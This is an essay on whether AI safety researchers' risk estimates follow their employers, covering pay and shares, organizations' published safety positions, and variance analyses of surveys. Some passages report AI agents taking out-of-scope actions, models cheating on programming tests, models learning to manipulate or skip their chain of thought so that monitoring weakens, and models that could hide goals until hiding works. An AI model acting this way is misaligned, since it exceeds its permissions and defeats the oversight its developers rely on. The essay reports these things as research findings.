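Some people argue that researchers who worry about AI should join AI companies because they are worried. A reader of Ellen's post reasoned that if they refuse a job, someone less concerned will take it. Colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a company where several people keep warning of extinction will take the danger more seriously than one where nobody warns of it. The reader even recommended jobs that make models more capable, because colleagues can dismiss a safety researcher's worries more easily than an engineer's.

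Others accept that newcomers' opinions will shift towards their colleagues', but think joining is worthwhile because the colleagues' opinions will shift too. Suppose nine people on a team put the risk at 10%, their company must choose between a candidate at 50% and another at 10%, and team members end up at the team's average. If the company hires the worried candidate, all ten settle at 14%. If it hires the other, the team stays at 10% and the worried candidate stays at 50% outside it. The average over all eleven people is 13.6% either way.

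Hiring a worried candidate moves concern into the company but doesn't create any. This helps if insiders with a little concern can do more than an outsider with a lot, but hurts if the field needed that person as an outspoken outsider. Newcomers probably move toward their senior colleagues' views more than the reverse, and if so, the total amount of concern falls.

Employees have had mixed success in influencing AI companies. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that staff support kept Sam Altman in charge of OpenAI in 2023, which shows that employees have power when they act together. But a group of safety staff, some very senior, left OpenAI in 2024 after failing to persuade its leaders to give safety enough priority. 80,000 Hours advises readers not to take a job mainly to influence a company's culture.

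The strategy should work best at Anthropic, because so many of its staff are worried. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalled that the company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable, later chose to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there until about August 2026, gives the company credit for its recent delays. Worried staff may have helped bring about those delays, but they did not stop the earlier changes.

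Coxon's case supports the claim that people listen to worried engineers, though he reached his audience by resigning. Axios reported that the post announcing his resignation had over 115 million views within about a day.

### Pay, shares and status

All these arguments assume that people form their beliefs before they choose a job. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* thought the main reason for working at a frontier company was that it "offers more money and status than working elsewhere". Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year in 2025, according to a participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay. Someone who has accepted such an offer has a motive to believe that the work is safe and useful.

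Shares in the employer add to the motive, because their value depends on the company's success. Staff at Google and Meta can sell theirs on the stock market, but staff at Anthropic and OpenAI long had few opportunities to sell. Companies also release shares to employees gradually, which rewards those who stay. 80,000 Hours reports that, for this reason, some people leave later than they think they should.

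One critic told Carlsmith that people who judge the safety of a company's models should refuse its shares, because an unfavorable judgment could cost them a fortune. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest but decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted money for donations, a family and his own projects, and he planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value.

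Another Anthropic employee said that the shares had almost no effect on his decisions, and that his colleagues' opinions and his secure, prestigious job biased him much more. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee had pledged half his shares to charity, but this doesn't remove his stake in the company's success. An employee said that Anthropic matches relatively early staff's share pledges three to one, up to half their holding. For someone who cares about those charities, the match makes the company's success matter more.

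Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which is good evidence that money doesn't always keep researchers from leaving. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably after receiving their shares. The Next Web reported that Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the risk and stayed, so shares can't explain his estimate either. They could still help explain why he stayed, though he may think, as Marks does, that his research makes extinction less likely.

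Zarkesh describes a subtler bias, driven more by pride than pay. He thinks Anthropic attracts people who see themselves as altruists and find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. They justify building frontier AI by saying they trust nobody else to lead, which gives them a reason to think badly of their competitors. As he saw other companies come to share Anthropic's concerns, he found his own work harder to justify. Coxon similarly told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help people justify pushing ahead.

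If Zarkesh is right, the bias doesn't have to lower anyone's p(doom). An employee can honestly put the risk at 40% and still fool themselves about how much their rivals would misbehave, or how little their own work speeds up AI. In the example of C and D, whether the company job is worth taking depends on those beliefs. High estimates from company researchers are therefore good evidence that they are not playing down the danger, but weak evidence that their reasons for staying are unbiased.

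Nonprofit staff have motives too. They often accept much lower pay, which is easier to bear if they believe company safety work is useless. Their friends and donors may admire people who refuse to join the companies. One participant in a discussion of the departures from OpenAI thought leaving in protest was partly a way to protect one's reputation among like-minded people.

### How to tell whether the belief or the job came first

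The best test would follow the same people over several years, starting before they applied for jobs. The two explanations predict different results.

| When researchers answer | If beliefs decide the job | If the job shapes beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Before they apply | Future company and nonprofit staff already disagree | They mostly agree |
| After two years in the job | The gap is about the same | The gap has grown, most of all among staff with the most to lose |
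| Around the time they leave | Their views change before they resign | Their views change after they have gone |

The survey would have to ask researchers for their p(doom), how hard they expect alignment to be, how much a typical safety job reduces the risk in each case, and what rival companies would do if one company stopped. C and D would have given nearly the same p(doom) before they applied, so asking only for that would wrongly suggest that beliefs had no effect on their choice.

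A change of opinion after joining a company would not prove bias, because staff see unreleased models and may learn something true from them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* acknowledges this possibility, but warns that new recruits' views tend to drift towards those of the people around them. Comparing colleagues with the same access but different financial stakes would help separate these explanations. If those with large holdings became more confident in their company than those with small ones, money would be a likelier cause than knowledge. But staff don't receive shares at random. Early employees usually hold the most, and they may have joined because they had more faith in the company.

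A cleaner comparison would be between applicants who narrowly get a place on a company's safety team and those who narrowly miss one. The two groups should have similar beliefs about risk when they apply, so any later gap probably comes from the job. A company could identify both groups from its hiring records, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

The evidence so far consists of individual cases, which point in different directions. Christiano's public estimates rose before he joined OpenAI's board, which is hard to explain by a wish to please an employer or to find a reassuring one. Carlsmith published his main views before he joined Anthropic, so readers will be able to see whether they change. Zarkesh reported that he recognized the extent of his "motivated reasoning" only after he left, as would be expected if a job influences a person's views. But he spent the next three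 months in hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, and these new surroundings may have influenced him just as the old ones had.

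## What do organizations' published positions tell a job applicant?

An applicant can learn more from published positions about an organization's methods than about how worried its staff are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all leave open how hard alignment will be, while MIRI gives a definite and very pessimistic answer. These positions could influence who applies to each organization, and experiments in other kinds of work show that the wording of a job advert changes who responds. But nobody appears to have tested whether AI safety researchers choose employers based on published positions.

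### Stated difficulty

Anthropic hedged most explicitly. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) placed the difficulty of building safe advanced AI "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible" and described three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

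Anthropic gave no probabilities for its optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. It expected its research to matter most in the intermediate one. In the pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety techniques fail and would raise the alarm. It also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it believed that greater machine intelligence could help align superintelligence, but called this "not yet proven". The document is undated, but OpenAI probably wrote it between February and June 2025, because it uses the name the UK's AI Security Institute took in February and the name its American counterpart dropped in June.

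Google DeepMind set out its position in April 2025 in a long technical paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes its plan as a roadmap rather than a solution and gives no odds of success. It plans for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work, so an applicant who mainly fears superintelligence learns that the plan does not yet cover it.

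MIRI's *The Problem* is far more definite. In it, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also conditional. MIRI's leadership thinks the field is "nowhere near" being able to give a superintelligence lasting, worthwhile goals.

METR, which tests the companies' models, wrote that humanity could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than people. It gave no probability and thought it was hard to predict when or how this might happen.

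| Organization | Stated difficulty | Bet on method | Date | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anywhere from very easy to impossible | Many kinds of experiment on frontier models | March 2023 | None marked |
| OpenAI | Unproven that smarter AI can align superintelligence | Gradual release, layered safeguards, methods that improve with the models | Early 2025 | Much starker essay by its chief scientist, September 2026 |
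| Google DeepMind | No estimate, many open problems | Train models to be aligned, then guard against failure | April 2025 | Accepted in June 2026 that alignment may never be fully solved |
| MIRI | Extremely hard, with extinction the default | A global ban and a long delay | February 2025 | Reposted August 2025 |
| METR | No estimate | Measure the danger and publish warnings | Undated | Updated as AI gains new abilities |

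### Can developers learn from weaker systems?

The positions differ most clearly on whether experience with today's models will carry over to much more powerful ones. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, developers can test safety methods as they go, and the methods need not work on arbitrarily capable systems. Progress could still be fast in calendar time under this assumption, and they accept that AI could automate research and leave people very little time to react.

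OpenAI now expects AGI to arrive through a series of increasingly useful systems, and its strategy rests on the belief that releasing each one teaches developers how to make the next one safe. It once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, which is partly why it initially withheld GPT-2. According to OpenAI, people who expected sudden jumps saw the launch of ChatGPT as harmful, while people who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

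MIRI argues that this kind of learning will not work for superintelligence, because many of the problems that matter do not appear in weaker systems and developers cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone. It compares testing a weak model to watching someone play a board game when they know they have an audience, then judging from that whether they would abuse power.

Smooth progress in abilities would not refute MIRI's position, because a model's skills could grow steadily while its reasons to hide its goals appear only once hiding them would work. But some dangerous behaviour has appeared early. According to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people in the 2026 incident at Hugging Face but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training. Developers could study that failure long before superintelligence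 exists.

Pachocki also gave MIRI's side some support. OpenAI checks how its models generalize mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, and he reported that this method is becoming less reliable. The models increasingly mix reasoning with communication that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. If this continues, developers will see less of the models' reasoning as the models become more dangerous.

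An applicant can have a view on whether weak AI systems will reveal the problems of strong ones without having a p(doom). Someone who expects they will has reason to value the companies' experiments. Someone who doesn't is closer to MIRI, which doubts in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* that even a well-funded crash programme could identify adequate solutions to alignment. METR's work depends partly on the same question, because early warnings help only if the danger becomes visible in time.

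### What the job would involve

The texts are more specific about daily work. Shah and colleagues set out two lines of defence. In the first, AI systems help people judge answers that are too difficult to judge unaided. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, and developers would then train the model on those judgements. In the second, developers treat the model as an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly in case the training has failed.

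They considered their plan closest to Anthropic's, with more emphasis on monitoring, security and making training hold up in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI focused on automating alignment research, which they saw as a way to speed up the work rather than the main goal. These comparisons drew on Anthropic's 2023 text and an OpenAI plan from 2022, so they show how the companies' published positions differed in those years.

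Shah and colleagues also think that agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) and formal methods, which can prove that software meets a specification, deserve investment. They leave this work to others and focus on techniques that fit into current AI development, because powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) reviewed the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found little or no work on making systems safe by design, for example through formal proofs. A researcher who thinks only proofs will be enough had few colleagues doing that work at these companies then, regardless of what the companies wrote about the difficulty of making AI safe.

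In *Careers*, the nonprofit METR describes its work as measuring what AI systems can do on their own, studying their ability to evade monitoring, and publishing risk assessments. MIRI's call for a global ban implies much more work on policy and persuasion than on models.

### Positions that go out of date

As of mid-2026, Anthropic's 2023 text had no revision note, and parts of it were out of date. The company had thought that the most promising path to safe systems might be to reward models for using sound, understandable steps rather than for reaching the right outcome. The cheating on programming tests that worried Leike in early 2025 is a typical result of rewarding outcomes. Anthropic also wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, but according to Zarkesh, that reluctance did not last.

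The idea that alignment has a range of possible difficulties has lasted better. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger used Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's graph of difficulty levels to explain what makes alignment hard.

OpenAI's tone changed more visibly. In early 2025 it thought that releasing models helped safety. In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki, its leading scientist, concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He signed the essay in his own name, but OpenAI quoted his call for "extreme caution" in a policy text and promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, covers isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff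 use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. An applicant who read only the 2025 page would underestimate how worried Pachocki had become.

Google DeepMind's change was smaller. In June 2026 it acknowledged in another roadmap that alignment may never be fully solved, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), but the second line of defence in the 2025 paper already allowed for that possibility.

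### Why people might sort themselves by text

The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a general mechanism for this sorting, the attraction-selection-attrition model, in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People are drawn to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations hire those who seem to fit, and people who fit badly leave, so staff become more alike over time. Schneider used "selection" only for the employer's choice, not for people's decisions about where to apply. His model leaves out influence, so an organization can become uniform even if nobody changes their mind.

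In 1998, Schneider and three colleagues tested this prediction with personality scores from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations. They found that managers in the same organization did resemble one another. The study measured personality rather than beliefs about AI, and it cannot show which of the three steps caused the resemblance.

A published position would mainly affect the attraction step. People can use it to rule themselves out before an interview, and those who apply can infer from it which views an interviewer will probably expect.

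The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak explained in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) why workers and organizations both gain from a good match. In their model, a worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that a project succeeds. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by *e*²/2. Success brings a bonus *b* and, if the worker shares the organization's mission, satisfaction *θ*. The worker's expected payoff is *e*(*b* + *θ*) − *e*²/2, which is highest when *e* = *b* + *θ*. A worker who doesn't care about the mission needs a bonus of 0.5 to choose *e* = 0.5, while one with *θ* = 0.3 needs only 0.2. Workers therefore tend to end up at organizations whose missions they share, and those organizations can pay them less for the same effort.

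AI safety fits the model imperfectly. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", so it does not rely on its mission to make people accept much lower base pay, though company shares can still make the difference in total pay large. Nearly everyone in the field shares the mission of preventing a catastrophe, but they disagree about which work would prevent one. The satisfaction in the model would therefore have to depend on a belief about what works as well as on a cause.

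### Experiments with job adverts

Hedblom, Hickman and List tested whether a mission attracts applicants in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They set up their own firm, advertised real jobs and varied both the pay and whether the advert presented the work as socially beneficial. The social message raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. It also attracted more productive workers who made fewer mistakes.

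A change in who applies for a job need not carry over to who is hired. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in a national drive to recruit community health workers in Zambia. In some districts, chosen at random, the adverts stressed career prospects, and in others they stressed service to the community. The career adverts attracted applicants who were, on average, less concerned with helping others. But the people recruiters hired from these applicants were just as concerned with helping others as those hired elsewhere, and more talented. Child malnutrition was 25% lower in the areas they served.

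AI companies turn away most applicants to their safety teams. If they choose mainly on skill, a published position could change applicants' average belief while leaving the staff's almost unchanged. If interviewers also prefer people who agree with them, hiring would add to the position's effect.

Neither experiment varied a belief about the future, and wanting to help a community is different from agreeing with a forecast. Neither job resembled expert research. The two studies make it plausible that an organization's published position affects who applies, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in AI safety.

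### How a hedged text could attract both camps

Suppose 100 people are looking for safety jobs, with 25 each at a p(doom) of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%. One organization publishes a hedged text that leaves open how difficult the problem is, and another publishes a pessimistic text that only the 90% group can accept. The 90% group splits evenly between the two, and everyone else applies to the hedged organization. The pessimistic organization's applicants average 90%. The hedged organization's average about 39%, six points below the 45% average of all 100 people, so almost all of the gap between the two organizations comes from the pessimistic one.

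The 2021 survey fits this mechanism, but influence or attrition at MIRI could have produced the same results.

Anthropic's text describes three scenarios, but it also commits the company to building large models, on the grounds that many serious safety problems can only be studied on them. Someone who thinks alignment is practically impossible will find that view among the scenarios, but they would still be working for a company that trains frontier models. Whether they apply depends on whether they trust the company to stop and raise the alarm if the evidence turns out badly, which is the kind of trust Carlsmith said he was reluctant to rely on.

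### Other readers

Job applicants are only one audience for these texts. Google DeepMind published a shorter version of its 2025 position for the public, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, in which Dragan, Shah and two colleagues (2025) wrote that they were "optimistic about AGI's potential" and that "even a small possibility of harm" must be taken seriously. All four also signed the technical paper, which gives risks that permanently destroy humanity as clear examples of the severe harms it covers. An applicant who read only the public version could easily think the team considers the danger small, although its wording is compatible with almost any probability of harm.

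The policy paper *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic's "very easy to impossible" line to support its claim that there is little scientific consensus on how difficult alignment is. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, OpenAI restated its commitment to safety and added that its alignment and safety teams had open roles.

Companies have reasons to stay vague. Calling alignment nearly impossible would invite regulators to stop them and alarm their investors, and calling it easy would put off many of the safety researchers they want to hire. Their vague statements are therefore weak evidence of what their leaders believe. MIRI has an interest in sounding certain because it campaigns for a ban, although its staff had already given very high risk estimates in the anonymous 2021 survey.

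Vague texts can still be useful. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* disagrees strongly with several of OpenAI's key assumptions but considers OpenAI's document strong if one grants them. An applicant could likewise decide whether they share the assumptions. A harder problem is separating an organization's strategy from how it communicates that strategy. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* disagrees with OpenAI on both and finds them hard to separate. The response belongs to a series whose pieces do not claim to speak for all of MIRI, so even a nonprofit with a definite position does not present its staff as unanimous.

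### Whether applicants act on the texts

There appears to be no published evidence that an organization's published position has changed where AI safety researchers apply, and the known cases give the idea little support. Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he expected to disagree with his colleagues about the risk. By November 2026, METR listed Ryan Greenblatt among its technical staff. His estimates are listed under Redwood Research in the table of named researchers. He has published detailed views on the risk, but METR's description of itself includes no probability to compare them with.

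An organization could test the idea easily by showing potential applicants one of two versions of its advert at random, one that leaves open how hard alignment is and one that takes a definite view. It could then ask everyone who applied for their p(doom) and how hard they expect alignment to be. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 90 applicants for each version. A staff survey would need as many people on each side, but there are far more applicants than staff. The organization would also need to compare the people it hired from each group, since in Zambia the difference between the two groups of applicants had disappeared by the hiring stage.

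## How much of the disagreement lies between organizations, and does sorting change the field's overall view?

In the 2021 survey, the only one that named employers, differences between organizations account for about 61% of the variance in risk estimates. Almost all of that comes from the gap between MIRI and everyone else, and without MIRI the employers differ no more than expected by chance. Sorting alone, in which people change jobs but keep their beliefs, does not change the field's overall view. That view changes when colleagues influence one another, organizations hire outsiders, or people leave the field.

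### Splitting the variance

Variance measures how spread out a set of estimates is by averaging their squared distances from the mean. If half of 100 researchers say 10% and half say 50%, the mean is 30%, each estimate is 0.2 away from it, and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 20 percentage points in this example.

Suppose *N* researchers work at several organizations. Organization *j* employs *n*ⱼ of them, and their estimates have an average of *m*ⱼ and a variance of *v*ⱼ. The average for the whole field is *m*. Then

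total variance = Σ (*n*ⱼ/*N*) *v*ⱼ + Σ (*n*ⱼ/*N*) (*m*ⱼ − *m*)²

The sum with *v*ⱼ in it is the within-organization variance, and the sum with *m*ⱼ − *m* is the between-organization variance. The identity holds because a person's difference from the field's average is their difference from their organization's average plus that average's difference from the field's. Squaring this produces a cross term, which disappears when summed over an organization because its members' differences from their own average add up to zero.

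The between share is the variance between organizations divided by the total variance. It is 0% when every organization has the same average view and 100% when views differ between organizations but not within them.

The 100 researchers now work in two organizations of 50. The table shows what happens as the less worried gather in organization A and the more worried in organization B.

| People at 10% and 50% in A | People at 10% and 50% in B | Average in A | Average in B | Between variance | Between share |
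|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 30 and 20 | 20 and 30 | 26% | 34% | 0.0016 | 4% |
| 35 and 15 | 15 and 35 | 22% | 38% | 0.0064 | 16% |
| 40 and 10 | 10 and 40 | 18% | 42% | 0.0144 | 36% |
| 45 and 5 | 5 and 45 | 14% | 46% | 0.0256 | 64% |
| 50 and 0 | 0 and 50 | 10% | 50% | 0.04 | 100% |

The pooled distribution is the same in every row, with 50 people at 10% and 50 at 50%. A survey that ignored employers would therefore give the same results for a perfectly mixed field and a perfectly sorted one. Someone who asked only their colleagues could see a difference, because in the 40/10 case the average answer would be 18% or 42% instead of 30%.

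The share of variance between organizations grows slowly at first because it depends on the square of the gap between their averages. In the 40/10 case, the averages are 24 points apart out of a possible 40, or 60%, so the share is 60% squared, or 36%. Sorting can therefore produce a noticeable gap between averages while leaving most of the variance inside organizations. Suppose company and nonprofit researchers are equally numerous and each group's estimates have a standard deviation of 24 points, like those of the 2026 safety leaders. A ten-point gap between the groups would account for 4% of the variance, and a 20-point gap for 15%.

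### The between share in the 2021 survey

Twenty-seven people named their employer in the 2021 survey and gave a figure for the misalignment question. The five at MIRI averaged 80% and the other 22 averaged 27.8%. For two groups, the between variance is the product of their shares of the sample, multiplied by the square of the gap:

5/27 × 22/27 × (0.80 − 0.278)² ≈ 0.041

The gap between MIRI and everyone else accounts for 57% of the total variance (0.072) in the 27 answers. Treating all five employers separately raises the figure only to 61%. The share of variance between organizations also depends on who was in the sample and how one calculates it.

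| Calculation from the 2021 answers | Between share |
|---|---|
| All five employers | 61% |
| MIRI against everyone else | 57% |
| The four employers other than MIRI | 11% |
| All five employers, using the research question | 58% |
| All five employers, using log-odds | 55% |
| All five employers, corrected for chance | 54% |
| MIRI against everyone else, if MIRI were 2% of the sample | 16% |
| Five most worried unnamed respondents counted as MIRI staff | 73% |
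| Five most worried unnamed respondents counted as OpenAI staff | 34% |

Using the survey's other question, on the effects of too little safety research, makes little difference to the result. Neither does using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds stretch the differences near 0% and 100%, so 1% and 2% are further apart than 50% and 51%.

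Small samples inflate the between-organization share because the averages of small groups differ by chance, even when beliefs are unrelated to employer. Two respondents listed CHAI as their employer, and they answered 15% and 63%. If either had skipped the survey, CHAI's average would have been 15% or 63% instead of 39%. If the 27 answers were shuffled at random among the five employers, the expected between-organization share would be 15%, not zero. This is the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of people minus one, or 4/26.

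The usual correction divides each sum of squared distances by its degrees of freedom (the number of values free to vary) instead of by the number of people. The squared distances of people from their own organization's average add up to 0.759, with 22 degrees of freedom, and those from the overall average add up to 1.949, with 26. The corrected share of the disagreement that lies between organizations is 1 − (0.759/22)/(1.949/26), or 54%.

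Among the 22 respondents outside MIRI, 11% of the disagreement lay between organizations, compared with the 14% (3/21) expected by chance. The answers show no sign that OpenAI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy attracted or produced different beliefs, though a sample this small could easily hide a moderate difference.

MIRI respondents gave all five of the highest answers in the survey, which a random shuffle would produce only once in about 81,000 tries. In the comments on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, one reader guessed each organization's average before seeing the results. The guesses were 60% for MIRI and between 8% and 18% for the others. They were too low for every organization that had respondents, but they implied a gap of about 48 points between MIRI and the rest, close to the real gap of 52. People in a small field may know which colleagues are more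 worried than others without knowing their actual estimates.

The share of disagreement that lies between organizations depends as much on MIRI's weight in the sample as on how far its views are from the others'. If MIRI had made up about 2% of the 2021 sample, as it did in the 2020 survey, and everyone's beliefs had stayed the same, the between-organization share would have been 16% instead of 57%. MIRI has a few dozen staff in a field of more than a thousand, so the 2020 proportion is closer to its actual share of the field. The best reading of the 2021 data is therefore that MIRI differed greatly from everyone else, but that this gap probably explained only a modest part of the field's disagreement.

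The share of disagreement that lies between organizations is uncertain because the unnamed respondents' employers are unknown, and no formula can fix that. Five of these respondents gave a risk of 70% or more. If all five worked at MIRI, the share would be 73%. If all five worked at OpenAI, it would be 34%, because estimates within OpenAI would range from 2% to 95% and its staff would disagree with one another far more than they seemed to.

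Several respondents warned about unstable answers, which lower the between-organization share of the variance. If each answer contained a random error with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the errors would add 0.01 to the within-organization variance, and removing them would raise the between-organization share from 61% to about 71%. Small samples bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and nobody has asked the same people twice to find out which effect is larger.

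### Disagreement and personal doubt

The same identity can separate disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* on forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The experts gave a range as well as a best guess for each quantity, such as the share of American working hours in which people would use generative AI by 2030, so each forecaster had their own variance. Over all such questions, forecasters' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variation and disagreement between them made up 51%.

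A p(doom) is a single probability without a range, but a similar calculation works. It treats the catastrophe as happening with the probability given by one of the 27 respondents, picked at random. Their average was 37.4%, so the variance of the outcome (1 if it happens and 0 if not) is 0.374 × 0.626, or 0.234. Disagreement between respondents contributes 0.072 of this, or 31%. The other 69% comes from the respondents' own uncertainty, because someone who answers 30% is not sure that things will go well. The between-organization variance of 0.044 is only 19% of the 0.234. If the average answer had been the same at all five employers, an outsider who trusted the respondents equally would still have faced most of the same uncertainty.

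Murphy and colleagues also compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. In the panel's February 2026 wave, the median forecast of the chance that AI progress by 2030 would be rapid was 20% among economists, 23% among industry and policy professionals, and 15% among computer scientists. The middle half of forecasts in each group spanned 15 to 20 percentage points, while the group medians differed by at most 8.

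The forecasts covered how fast AI will advance and spread, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether it will end in catastrophe. The industry group also represents frontier company staff poorly. When the panel began, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. Still, the results make it less likely that company and nonprofit researchers differ in p(doom) mainly because they expect different rates of progress.

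### Spread within groups in the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by several dates. The two groups' medians differed by a large factor, which was larger for earlier dates.

| AI causes extinction by | Median of AI experts | Median of superforecasters | Ratio |
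|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

People within each group disagreed by much larger factors. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts gave figures between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. For 2030, the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Even without the zeros and the most extreme tenth of answers, estimates for 2100 from the tournament's experts and superforecasters ran from about one in a million to 37%.

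By a rough calculation, the type of forecaster may explain little of the disagreement. The two groups' medians for 2100 differ by a factor of eight, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. If the groups were equal in size and each group's estimates had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the gap between them would account for about 8% of the variance. The 1.5 is an assumption, but the superforecasters' range of answers makes a much smaller value unlikely for them.

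This way of measuring disagreement treats the gap between one in a million and one in ten thousand as equal to the gap between 1% and 100%. Someone deciding whether to spend money on safety might care about the difference between 1% and 30% but not the difference between one in a million and one in ten thousand. In percentage points, the many superforecasters below 1% agree almost perfectly, and a few very worried people produce most of the variance. The choice of scale matters less for p(doom) estimates among AI safety researchers because almost everyone is above 1%, which is why the 2021 result hardly changed on the log-odds scale.

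Tiny probabilities may also partly reflect the question's format. The tournament's organizers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events. An Institute employee thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this, so some of the spread among the lowest estimates may come from people's unfamiliarity with such small numbers.

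The 15 participants who specialized in existential risk in general, the tournament group closest to the AI safety field, agreed much more closely about 2100. Their estimates for AI differed by only one or two factors of ten, with no outliers. Their agreement might come from shared knowledge, or from the social circles that first drew them to the subject. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to work on existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People at different organizations may therefore hold similar views because they have friends in common, and a breakdown by employer would miss that kind of sorting.

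### What happens when colleagues influence one another

Moving people between organizations does not change the pooled distribution unless they also change their minds. In the 40/10 case, suppose everyone's estimate shifts halfway towards the average of their own organization. In A, where the average is 18%, estimates of 10% rise to 14% and estimates of 50% fall to 34%. In B, where the average is 42%, estimates of 50% fall to 46% and estimates of 10% rise to 26%.

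Neither organization's average has changed, so the field's average is still 30% and the variance between organizations is still 0.0144. Everyone is now half as far from their organization's average, which cuts the variance within organizations from 0.0256 to 0.0064. Total variance falls from 0.04 to about 0.021, and the share between organizations rises from 36% to 69%. A survey of the field would find much less disagreement, although nobody had learned anything about AI.

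How much influence narrows the field depends on how sorted it was to begin with.

| Starting point | Total variance before | Total variance after everyone moves halfway | Between share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0% |
| 40/10 | 0.04 | 0.021 | 69% |
| Fully sorted | 0.04 | 0.04 | 100% |

Colleagues' influence on each other reduces disagreement most in a mixed field, because their views differ most there, and not at all in a fully sorted field.

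Sorting alone could also produce a between share of about 70%, if 46 of the 50 people in A had said 10% from the start and 46 of the 50 in B had said 50%. The total variance would then have stayed at 0.04, whereas influence would have reduced it to about 0.021. Measuring both the between share and the total variance over several years could therefore give some evidence about the cause, even without following individuals.

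The existing surveys are too different for that test. The standard deviation of all answers to the misalignment question was 29 points in 2021, and it was 24 among the safety leaders in 2026. Influence would produce a fall of roughly this size. If all 27 people who named an employer in 2021 had moved halfway to their organization's average, the standard deviation of their answers would have dropped from 27 points to 23. But a smaller proportion of MIRI staff among respondents would also lower the standard deviation, without anyone changing their mind. With the 2020 proportion of MIRI staff, the 2021 standard deviation would have been about 20 points. The questions also differed.

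Leaders change the field's average view only if those on one side sway their staff more than those on the other. Suppose that in the 40/10 case A's leaders think the risk is 10% and their staff move halfway towards them, while nobody at B changes their mind. The ten worried people at A go from 50% to 30%, so A's average falls from 18% to 14% and the field's from 30% to 28%. If B's leaders, at 50%, swayed their own staff just as much, the field's average would stay at 30%.

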